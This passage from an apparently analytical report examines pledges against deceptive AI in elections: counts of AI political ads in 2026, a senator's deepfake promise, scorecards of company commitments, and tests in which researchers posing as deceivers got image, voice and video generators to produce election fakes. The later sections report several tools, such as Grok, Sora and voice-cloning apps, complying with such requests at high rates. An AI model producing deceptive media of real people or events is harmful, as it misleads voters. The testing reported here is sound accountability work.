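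Consultants' overall use of AI grew. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 83% of political professionals in a survey the association released in 2026 used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of this use, such as drafting scripts, analyzing data and writing fundraising emails, is compatible with the 2023 statement, so the survey doesn't show how many consultants make deceptive videos.

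An AI pledge would have been easy to keep in the 2024 election. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the expected flood of AI misinformation never came, and people misled voters mostly with familiar methods such as text posts and out-of-context video. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that total spending on AI advertisements in that election cycle was less than $50,000. If every presidential candidate had signed Fowler's pledge in 2023, it would have looked very successful whether or not it changed anyone's behavior.

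### What the 2026 counts measure

Two years later the same researchers were counting AI advertisements in the hundreds. Their figures cover broadcast television, streaming television and digital advertising.

| Count published or running to | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Republican or conservative sponsors | Democratic or liberal sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
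| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% of ads | 18% of ads |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% of ads | 11% of ads |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% of ads | 12% of ads |

The Wesleyan Media Project found the advertisements for *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) by searching for AI disclaimers, following reports in the news and from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, and having its own coders flag anything that looked like AI. AdImpact also supplied the spending estimates.

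The count is a minimum because all of these methods depend on some clue that AI was involved, such as a disclaimer or an obvious deepfake. One advertisement in Maine, for example, showed Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate for governor on the back while the candidate held a pile of cash. A realistic AI-generated crowd with no disclaimer could easily escape notice, and federal law does not require a disclaimer.

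Part of the growth during 2026 may also come from more thorough searching. In May the coders had just started and were behind on recent advertisements, so some advertisements in the September count may have aired earlier. But 20 of the first 33 had premiered since the start of April, which suggests that use was rising quickly. The increase since 2024, from under $50,000 to $137 million, is much too large for better searching to explain most of it.

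The share of advertisements with a disclaimer fell between May and October. Campaigns may have become less open about using AI, but the change in method could produce the same pattern. The researchers relied heavily on disclaimers and press reports at first, so labeled advertisements were probably overrepresented. As coders watched more footage, they would have found more unlabeled advertisements even if campaigns had not changed their behavior. The true share with a disclaimer is probably below 27%, since the advertisements the researchers missed are likely to be mostly unlabeled.

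In September, campaigns also spent more on each unlabeled advertisement (roughly $550,000) than on each labeled one (roughly $350,000). Unlabeled advertisements made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so voters were probably even less likely to see a disclaimer than the count of advertisements suggests.

Few of the missing disclaimers were broken promises, because most sponsors had made none. Many sponsors were not breaking a law either. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

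Not every AI advertisement is deceptive. Rick Jackson, a billionaire running for governor of Georgia, released a four-minute AI-generated country music video about his rise from an Atlanta housing project. Other campaigns use AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. By contrast, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an advertisement in which a synthetic version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. The Wesleyan totals include all of these uses, so a pledge against deceptive AI use would have covered only some unknown part of the $137 million, while a pledge to label AI content would have covered all of it.

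### Why Republicans used more AI

By October 11, Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the AI advertisements and 88% of the spending on them. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new techniques because they worry about how their own supporters will react. Republican leaders, especially President Trump, have openly supported the AI industry, so Republican campaigns have less reason to expect a bad reaction. Daily AI use was also more common among Republicans than Democrats in the consultants' survey.

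Ridout's explanation implies that the count may be biased. If Democratic voters dislike AI more, Democratic campaigns have more reason to use it in ways that nobody will notice, and the researchers would miss more of their advertisements. This could exaggerate the gap, though it seems unlikely to explain a difference of almost seven to one.

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final total from a report by Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute. It also attributed 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups, which is hard to reconcile with Wesleyan's October figures. Republican sponsors had about 178 of the 220 advertisements on October 11. To reach 90% by election day, the list would have had to gain almost 200 more in about three weeks, all Republican. The 90% may be the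 Republican share of spending, which had already reached 88%, or it may come from a different list. The $187 million is plausible either way, since it implies another $50 million in the most expensive weeks of the campaign.

### Jon Ossoff's promise

One candidate did make a promise specific enough to check. In fall 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, attacked the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff, with a deepfake. In the video, a synthetic Ossoff says he knows his vote during that year's government shutdown would hurt farmers, but he has "only seen a farm on Instagram." Ossoff had said none of this. Collins's campaign made the video from Ossoff's official portrait and added a notice calling it a spoof. Critics found the notice barely legible on a phone, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos,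 deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026).

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution then asked each of the leading Senate campaigns whether it would "commit to not using deepfakes" that misattributed or fabricated an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters (*Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in*, 2025). Only Ossoff's campaign gave a plain yes. The campaign of Derek Dooley, another Republican, mocked Collins for "shooting himself in the foot" but did not make the same commitment. Buddy Carter, a third Republican, did not respond. Collins's campaign said it was pleased with the attention and would "continue to use all methods permissible under the law."

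Ossoff did not have to give up deepfakes, because he had not been using them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described Collins as the first major candidate in Georgia to use one against an opponent. Ossoff had also warned about the technology before he became a target, according to the headline of the newspaper's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025).

Ossoff seems to have kept his word. When the newspaper reviewed the use of AI in Georgia's campaigns in May 2026, it described advertisements or tools from several Republican candidates and a Republican committee, but nothing from Ossoff. The review could have missed something, but his opponents had a strong reason to publicize a broken promise, and the promise's wording would have made a breach easy to demonstrate.

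Ossoff's advertising was not always accurate, however. In June 2026 he ran an advertisement stating that Collins had "admitted" that Trump was in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. PolitiFact's *Did Mike Collins admit that Trump was in the Epstein files* rated this "Mostly False" because the advertisement left out context. Collins had speculated that Trump would be in the files for having flagged Epstein's criminal behavior. Ossoff could therefore keep his promise about deepfakes and still mislead voters about what his opponent had said. There is no reason to think that the promise pushed him toward leaving out context, which campaigns did long before AI.

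The promise probably changed little. Ossoff had not used deepfakes before making it, and his party seldom used AI in advertisements. He had also been the victim of a deepfake, so he could use the promise to draw a contrast with Collins. His aide did so at once, telling the newspaper that a candidate would need a deepfake only if "they didn't think they could win on their own." But Ossoff made the promise a year before the election, and it might have mattered later. If a staff member had proposed a deepfake in the last week of October, the campaign would have known that reporters had a record of its earlier answer. Nobody outside the campaign can tell whether that happened.

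Ossoff's behavior also fits poorly with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a campaign does worst by abstaining while its rival deceives. He made his promise after Collins had used a deepfake, and he did not make it conditional on Collins stopping. Either he expected deepfakes to win him few votes, or he expected to gain from refusing to use them.

### What refusing cost, and what the promise left out

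Dooley's campaign mocked Collins for the video, and a conservative radio host called him a "dirtbag" on the air. The criticism did not persuade his campaign to promise anything, and the attention may have helped it more than the criticism hurt. Even people who object to deepfakes have other reasons to support a candidate. Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, the Republican state legislators who led the effort to outlaw deceptive campaign deepfakes in Georgia, had both endorsed Collins for the Senate.

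Polls suggest that voters would punish deceptive AI use much more than campaigns seem to expect. In a survey by the consultants' foundation, 95% of likely voters considered it unacceptable to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Yet Paxton's campaign made such a video. The experiment by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that voters may disapprove of a deepfake without changing their vote.

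Ossoff's promise would have allowed much of the AI advertising in Georgia, even if every candidate had made it. In December 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, ran a digital advertisement timed to a championship football game. It featured two realistic AI-generated sportscasters, but they were fictional and the committee was not a candidate. Greg Dolezal, a Republican running for lieutenant governor, used AI to show armed Muslims terrorizing a woman in suburban Georgia. Members of both parties condemned the advertisement, but it did not fabricate a rival's words. Dolezal later released a second advertisement with a similar message but no AI graphics, so a ban on synthetic media might have changed only how he presented it.

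Outside groups later targeted Ossoff with AI too. In an undated clip transcribed in Grabien's *Sen. Ossoff on AI-Generated Deepfake of Him in Campaign Ad*, he demanded that one deepfake come down immediately and apparently called on Collins to condemn it. California's code would have required a signatory to do something similar if supporters used such methods, but the newspaper had asked the candidates only about their own conduct.

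### What a cycle without a common pledge can show

The two parties had no shared pledge against deceptive AI use in the 2026 midterms, so those elections cannot show whether one would have reduced it. But they illustrate how badly a simple comparison could mislead someone trying to evaluate such a pledge.

Comparing campaigns that signed a pledge with those that refused can make the pledge look effective even if it changed nothing. Suppose every Democratic campaign had signed a pledge against AI advertising in January 2026, every Republican campaign had refused, and nobody's behavior had changed as a result. By October the signatories would have had about 26 AI advertisements and the non-signatories about 178, entirely because of differences between the parties unrelated to the pledge.

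Comparing one election with the next would be no more reliable. Without any pledge, spending on AI advertisements was close to zero in 2024 and rose more than 2,700-fold by October 2026. A pledge covering only the 2024 election would have seemed to work perfectly, and one that began with the 2026 election would have seemed to fail completely, though both impressions could be wrong. A pledge that cut 2026 spending by a third, from $205 million to $137 million, would have had a large effect and still left a record total.

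Wesleyan's list gives researchers a running count of advertisements, with estimated spending, across many races, which researchers in Europe lacked. But in 2026 there was no set of promises to compare with it. The Atlanta newspaper's question would be a good way to collect them, because it named a specific act and went to every leading campaign in the race. Newspapers could run a randomized trial in 2028 by asking it only in randomly chosen races. Collins's answer was useful even though he promised nothing, because voters learned from it, a year before the election, what kind of advertising to expect from him.

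## How companies scored on their own reports

Campaign advertisements are public, but most of what AI companies promised happens inside the company. People checking the industry pledges therefore began by asking the companies what they had done or by reading the companies' own publications. The two fullest scorecards are the Brennan Center's assessment of the Munich accord and Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments.

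### Who replied

The accord's signatories had three chances to report. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent 26 of the 27 companies nine questions and gave them ten days to answer (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2024, *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments*). In September the companies could post updates on the accord's website. In December the Brennan Center emailed all 27 to ask for a written statement.

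| Chance to report | Companies that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Warner's letter, May 2024 | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| The accord's website, September 2024 | 14 of 27 | 52% |
| The Brennan Center's email, December 2024 | 12 of 27 | 44% |

Press reports gave a lower count of replies to Warner's letter than the Brennan Center, which gives only a percentage, but the two can be reconciled. MeriTalk listed 19 companies whose replies Warner published on August 7, and Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) gave the count as 19 out of 24. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, dated its reply August 8, about eleven weeks after the deadline and a day after Warner published the others. *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), the release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, now lists 20 replies. Microsoft's reply also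 covered its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn, which had signed separately, so the total is 22 of 26, or 85%. Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not answer, and Warner's office never wrote to the 27th signatory, Zefr.

The figure for the website is also open to dispute. The Brennan Center reports that fewer than half of the companies used the site, but the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* has entries from 14. Counting GitHub and LinkedIn as part of Microsoft would make the total 12 of 25, just under half.

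Warner thanked the companies for their replies but found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement" of their policies. He also said that few of the companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it.

### How the Brennan Center graded the replies

The Brennan Center rated every reply on each of the eight commitments. A company "met" a commitment if it described specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples, and "partially met" it if its claims were broad or incomplete. If it provided no information, the rating was "not met". The Brennan Center marked commitments that did not fit a company's business as not applicable. Each company's final score combined its best ratings from the three chances. The staff accepted every claim as true.

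On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments. Even in their letters to Warner, which had no length limit, they addressed only 75%.

The label "not met" is misleading because none of these ratings was based on evidence of a broken promise. By the Brennan Center's own breakdown, 65.5% of them went to companies that sent no report, and the other 34.5% went to companies whose reports didn't mention the commitment. Not reporting does count against a company on the sixth commitment, which was to tell the public what it was doing, but it is poor evidence about the other seven.

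The company tables published by the Brennan Center allow some comparisons:

| Company | Chances used | Met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Snap | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| LG AI Research | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| NetApp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

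Google and OpenAI were the only companies to meet all eight commitments. Replying often did not guarantee a good score. LG replied at all three opportunities but fully met no commitments, while Snap met four with a single detailed letter. X met only the commitment to address deceptive content, by describing its policies. It told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain how they tried to detect it.

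Some of the differences in scores depend on what the companies were asked. None of Warner's nine questions covered the accord's second commitment, assessing models for election risks. Microsoft, Meta, Adobe and OpenAI did not mention such assessments in their letters, so all four initially got "not met" for that commitment. The Brennan Center (2025) later emailed companies, inviting them to address the numbered commitments one by one, and OpenAI replied with an account of its testing. Without that email, OpenAI would have had the same totals as Microsoft. Microsoft also replied but again did not mention risk assessments, though it may still have carried some out.

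A company's score could depend heavily on its press office, as Amazon's did. Amazon's statement arrived on January 28, 2025, twelve days after the deadline, because the person handling the request had gone on leave and other staff were unexpectedly absent. The statement raised the number of commitments Amazon had met from three to five. One of the two added was assessing models for election risks, although Amazon described tests for chemical, biological and other dangers and did not mention elections. IBM failed the same commitment partly because it did not refer to deceptive election content in its letter.

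NetApp, which sells data storage and has no social media platform, failed all eight commitments, including the one to look for deceptive content on platforms. The Brennan Center excused the chip designer Arm, which also has no social media platform, from that commitment and three others.

### The companies' defense

The companies' main defense is that they did a lot. In the AI Elections Accord updates, Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries, and a portal where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. OpenAI had begun adding C2PA data to images from its generator DALL·E 3. ElevenLabs had released a public tool for checking whether its software made a recording. TikTok had started reading C2PA data in uploaded files to label AI content automatically. Outsiders could check several of these specific claims.

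A few signatories linked specific changes to the accord. GitHub, where programmers share code, wrote that it had banned tools designed to create disinformation "in line with our commitments as a signatory". LinkedIn said it now labeled files carrying C2PA data "to further the Tech Accord's goals". Stability AI, which makes image generators, told Warner that since signing the accord, it had begun to block high-risk political prompts before its assistant produced anything. Of everything the companies reported, these statements come closest to showing that the accord had an effect. But a company writing for the accord's website has a reason to credit the accord, and LinkedIn might have added the labels anyway, since its parent company had helped found C2PA.

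Other entries were less relevant. The updates were supposed to cover progress since February 2024, but Meta listed a rule for advertisers from January and TikTok listed a labeling requirement from the year before. LG cited a chatbot for its own employees, saying that it gives sources for its answers. Meta also announced that it was moving the label from the post into a menu when AI had only edited a picture, which made the label less visible.

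Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players*, reported that the companies said in November 2024 they were working to fulfill their White House commitments. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, called the commitments "a foundation for a lot of the work" with policymakers. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, was more skeptical. Quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he thought most companies were technically keeping most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported problems, but several excluded reports of ways to get a model to help with misuse.

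### Scoring the White House commitments

For each of the 16 companies, Wang and colleagues searched blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents that the company had released by the end of 2024, rather than relying on replies. A company got a point for an indicator if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what the commitment described. They did not use leaks or journalism, so companies largely controlled their own scores.

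The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, or 4 of the 30, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

A zero means that the researchers found no evidence, and they could easily have missed some. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader scorecard of how open AI developers are, gives an idea of how much researchers can miss. After 13 companies saw their draft scores, they clarified, corrected or updated what they had disclosed on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators.

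The scorers also had to make many judgment calls. The two researchers' first scores matched in 75.6% of cases, which is only about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if each had said yes at random about half the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion with their colleagues. The scorers for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* matched in 89.4% of cases. Part of the difference is probably due to the vague wording of the commitments, which Wang and colleagues used word for word as their indicators. The Index's indicators did not come from a government pledge.

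Companies got the benefit of the doubt when a promise was too vague to test. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, even though encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. (The paper lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, but the averages are correct only if it was 50%.) The first group's two extra months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act and publish. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises suited the first group's business better.

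Inflection signed in July and scored 36.7%, below the average of the later group. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The Forum has published guidance on meeting commitments of this kind. The July text used several of the six companies' models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, to define how powerful a new model had to be before the promises applied. Promises about testing and guarding such models suit OpenAI much better than Salesforce, which mainly sells business software.

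The gap could have arisen even if none of the 15 companies had changed its behavior, so it is not evidence that signing earlier improved their conduct.

### Why watermarking scored 92%

Companies did best on the promise to mark AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. Fourteen of the 16 scored 100%. But eight of the 16, including Anthropic and the data company Palantir, made no models that produce sound or images, so they passed by default. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

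That is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of the eight companies sit on C2PA's steering committee and scored 100%. Stability AI lost some points, and Apple scored 0%. The scores do not show that the pledge caused the marking, because Adobe and Microsoft had helped found C2PA before the White House asked for commitments. They also do not measure what share of a company's images carried a mark, or how many marks survived an upload.

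Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure is impossible, because eleven of the 16 companies scored 0% and none scored 100%. With three indicators, the other five could have scored at most 66.7% each, which would make the overall average only 20.8%. The study's abstract for the NeurIPS conference also gives 17%.

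The highest and lowest scores show how much this method depends on what companies like to publish. Companies have good reason to announce that they mark their images, but describing their security could help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The companies could fairly object that they lost points for not publishing things they never promised to publish. Still, at least one company met each security indicator with public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

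The two scorecards also differ on similar promises. Wang and colleagues gave no company the point for the White House indicator on supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI. The Brennan Center judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Adobe and OpenAI had all met the accord's commitment to raise public awareness. The accord's commitment concerns deceptive election content, while the White House indicator concerns AI in general. But OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, which seems to count toward both. A company's score can evidently depend on how strict the grader is as well as on what the company did.

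### Case studies instead of scores

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, news organizations and civil society groups, instead publishes case studies in which supporters of its voluntary framework describe how they applied it. The framework, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, covers the development, creation and sharing of synthetic media. *From Principles to Practices* (Partnership on AI, 2024) collects the first 11 case studies, including ones from Adobe and the BBC. The organization published five more that November, from Meta, Microsoft, Truepic, the child safety group Thorn and researchers at Stanford (Partnership on AI, 2024).

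Case studies can explain decisions that a scorecard would count as failures. In Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google recommends prominent labels where deception could do serious harm, but argues that a plain "made with AI" label can sometimes make it harder for people to judge what to trust. The November studies also discuss how to treat pictures that AI has only edited, and the risk that people will stop noticing labels if they see too many. These are reasonable grounds for a step like Meta's decision to move some labels into a menu. But less prominent labels also annoy fewer customers, and a reader who has only the company's account can't tell which reason mattered more.

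Nobody grades the case studies, and they don't cover the same questions at every company, so they can't show which companies kept their promises. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) draws recommendations for the whole field from 18 of them, which it calls a "limited sample". The case studies are probably more useful than either scorecard for learning how to label well, but they are a weaker check on adherence because a supporter with an embarrassing failure is unlikely to offer it as an example.

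### Why reports are weak evidence of conduct

Even accurate figures can be uninformative. TikTok told the Brennan Center that, in one quarter of 2024, it found more than 97% of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules before anyone reported them. That percentage leaves out videos that were never removed, so it would be the same whether TikTok had missed 10 deceptive videos or 10,000. TikTok also reported that 37 million creators had used its AI label, but not what share of AI videos had the label. Microsoft reported that its awareness campaigns had reached more than 350 million people outside the United States, but not whether any of them became better at spotting fakes.

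This way of grading can also penalize candor. Adobe told Warner that it did not consider detection tools accurate enough yet and was concentrating on provenance data instead. The Brennan Center cited this defensible view among its reasons for rating Adobe's detection work as only partial. A company that had bought an unreliable detector and praised it in a letter might well have scored higher. If companies expect more scorecards like this, they have a reason to write longer letters, which takes much less work than finding more deepfakes.

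Because both scorecards rated only signatories, and only once, they can't show whether a pledge changed what a company did. A company that had marked its images for years scored the same as one that began because of its promise. Most company documents are dated, so researchers could fairly easily apply the same 30 indicators to what each company had published by June 2023, just before the first signatures, and to developers that never signed, such as Midjourney. That would allow a difference-in-differences estimate of how pledges affect what companies disclose, which may differ from how they affect what companies do.

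Both groups of researchers recommend better reporting. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it changed what they did. The audits seem more promising, provided that the auditors test products as well as checking management systems. Responsible Care's auditors checked only management systems.

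Later scorecards have mostly measured other things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' written safety policies and scores "we may consider" lower than "we will", so a company could score well for a firm promise and then break it. In June 2026 the election security group Verified Voting was still asking companies for regular transparency reports and a commitment to extend the accord to future elections. Its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) noted that some companies might already have suitable policies, but said "policies are not enough."

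By then the Brennan Center had begun testing products itself. The researchers included Abdiaziz Ahmed, who had sent the center's emails to the companies in 2024. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most of the chatbots tested could not recognize AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that when the researchers retested six image generators that October, only one company had made real improvements in safety.

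## Tests of AI products and platforms

Both scorecards relied on what companies chose to publish or put in a letter, but researchers can test products without the companies' help. They can ask an image generator for a fake photograph of a candidate, or upload an AI video to a platform and check whether a label appears.

A company can do badly on these tests without breaking a pledge, because neither of the main industry pledges included a promise to refuse requests for fakes. In the White House commitments, companies promised to mark AI-generated images and audio. In the Munich accord, they promised at most "reasonable precautions" against a narrow class of election fakes, and only through 2024. A company whose tool makes a fake picture of a candidate may have failed to enforce its own usage policy but kept both pledges.

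### Requests for election fakes in 2024

On March 6, 2024, nineteen days after the accord's launch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that monitors online hate speech, published a test of four image generators. Researchers tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on Midjourney, OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney, the only one of the four makers that had not signed the accord, had the highest rate, 65%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI tools can generate misleading election images, claim researchers* (2024).

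If each tool got all 40 prompts, Midjourney made 26 misleading images out of 40, and the three signatories' tools together made about 40 out of 120, or a third. The signatories did better, but they had probably been stricter before they signed, because nineteen days was too short for the accord to have changed much. The test also covered more than the accord did. According to the center's summary page, *Fake Image Factories*, the center counted images that could support false claims of election fraud, and many such images would show no candidate or election official.

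Midjourney then made its own, narrower promise to block all requests for images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reported that a follow-up test that June produced misleading images of the two men in 50% of attempts. Midjourney had clearly failed to keep its promise, which was easy to show because it had named the two people it would block.

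Voice tools did worse. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested whether six popular tools (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed) would imitate politicians making false statements. The tools complied in 193 of 240 attempts (80%), according to the accompanying announcement, *Leading AI voice-cloning tools ‘easily manipulated’ to produce convincing election disinformation* (2024). Only ElevenLabs had signed the accord. If each tool got 40 attempts, the other five complied in at least 153 of their 200 (77%), even if ElevenLabs never refused.

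The most useful comparison from 2024 is *Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, August 2024). Working for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, Brewster and Rubinson gave the same 20 prompts to three image generators, including Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and X offers to its users. Most of the prompts did not involve candidates, but three were for invented scenes of Trump or Biden, such as Trump asleep at the Republican convention.

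| Tool | Had its maker signed the Munich accord? | Images made from 20 prompts | Invented scenes of Trump or Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | X had, xAI had not | 16 | 3 of 3 |
| Midjourney | No | 9 | 0 of 3 |
| DALL-E | Yes (OpenAI) | 2 | 0 of 3 |

On the pictures closest to what the accord covers, Midjourney, which had not signed, did as well as OpenAI. The tool on a signatory's platform made every picture requested. Midjourney did better than in June. It may have fixed the gaps, perhaps because of the bad publicity, but NewsGuard's requests may also have been easier to catch because they used the men's names.

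OpenAI's restraint also seems to predate the accord. Brewster and Rubinson trace it to the safety documentation for DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. So even the best result in this test is weak evidence that the accord had an effect.

### Newer image, video and voice tools

By October 2025 some AI companies had relaxed their rules on public figures. The Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University, tested six generators for Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), asking each to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Grok accepted every name and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT accepted about half, including JD Vance and Kamala Harris. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest tools until that month, when a new version began to accept Trump, Biden and others. OpenAI's new video app, Sora, refused to depict anyone who had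 not opted in.

A picture of a politician at a protest may be harmless, so this test measured how permissive the tools were, not how often they deceive people. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed both industry pledges, and their tools still ranged from almost completely open to almost completely closed. OpenAI's image generator was fairly permissive, while its video app was strict. The company explained that it was stricter with video because realistic video raises more serious concerns about likeness and deception.

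Sora's restrictions were much looser for events than for people. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested the tool for NewsGuard with 20 false claims that had recently spread online and did not center on named officials. Sora made realistic videos for 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. The Munich accord's definition of deceptive content would have covered that video if the accord had still been in force. Sora blocked requests to depict Trump and Musk. It once produced a lookalike of Ukraine's President Zelensky but blocked the same request days later, so OpenAI may have tightened its restrictions in between.

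Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, gave Google's Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims, and it made images for all of them. Nine of the prompts involved public figures. In three cases it added convincing details that nobody had requested, such as the face of a real news anchor. Its 100% rate is worse than Sora's 80%, but the two aren't directly comparable. The testers gave Sora up to three chances at each claim, which made it look worse, and left out the claims about officials that it was most likely to refuse.

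Tests in early 2026 again showed large differences between tools. When NewsGuard asked for fake photographs of Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians, Grok made all five, while Gemini refused the one with Trump, according to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026). In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tried to get three voice assistants to narrate 20 false news stories as if they were true. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each complied about half the time, and Amazon's Alexa+ never did. Amazon attributed this to its safeguards and its agreements with news organizations, which supply Alexa+ with accurate reporting.

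OpenAI, Google and Amazon had made the same promises on synthetic media, so those promises can't explain why one company's assistant refused every request while the other two often complied. No pledge covered the requests anyway, because the assistants spoke in their own voices and impersonated nobody. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, the Brennan Center retested six image generators and found real improvement at only one company, which also suggests that makers' current policies differ far more than the pledges they signed.

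All these testers acted as users who wanted to deceive people. Their percentages indicate how often such a user would succeed, but are little help in estimating what share of a tool's ordinary output is deceptive.

### Which generators mark their images

Marking AI-generated content is a fairer test of the pledges, since the White House signatories did promise it. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig made images with 50 widely used systems, searched the files for metadata and invisible watermarks, and checked each provider's documentation. They found that 19 systems (38%) used machine-readable marks, five of them on only some images. Nine systems could add a visible mark, but five of those let users avoid or remove it, in some cases by paying.

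The researchers did not sort the systems by pledge, but their results make it possible:

| Systems | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Run by White House signatories: ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe Firefly, DreamStudio, Bing Image Creator | 5 of 5 |
| Run by other companies that build their own models: Craiyon, Ideogram, Leonardo.Ai, Midjourney, Runway, xAI | 4 of 6 |
| All others, mostly apps built on someone else's model | 10 of 39 |

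All five signatories mark their images, compared with 14 of the 45 others (31%), but that comparison is unfair because most of the 45 are small apps. Among the other companies that build their own models, 4 of 6 mark their images, and a single company changing its practice would shift that figure considerably. Selection could easily explain the whole gap, since Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the C2PA standard before they made any pledge. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest there is also a commercial motive, because many of the companies that mark images also run search engines or media platforms and don't want to fill them, or their own training data, with unmarked AI images.

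The marks also tended to be missing when someone other than the developer deployed the model. Stability AI's own app marked its images, but two of its models left no detectable mark when the researchers ran them on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Both models were older than Stability AI's White House promise, which covered only new systems.

The same promise included tools for checking whether a company's system had made a particular file. In October 2025 OpenAI had a detector for Sora videos but kept it for internal use. Users could ask ChatGPT instead, but in a NewsGuard test it failed to recognize about 92% of Sora videos whose visible watermark the testers had removed, and 7.5% of those that still had one, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. Of the six public detectors that Indicator found in August 2026, only one recognized every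 test image from its own company's generator.

### One video from generator to platform

A mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it and tells them. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained C2PA data naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All the platforms' owners except Pinterest had signed the Munich accord.

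| Step | What happened | Who had promised what |
|---|---|---|
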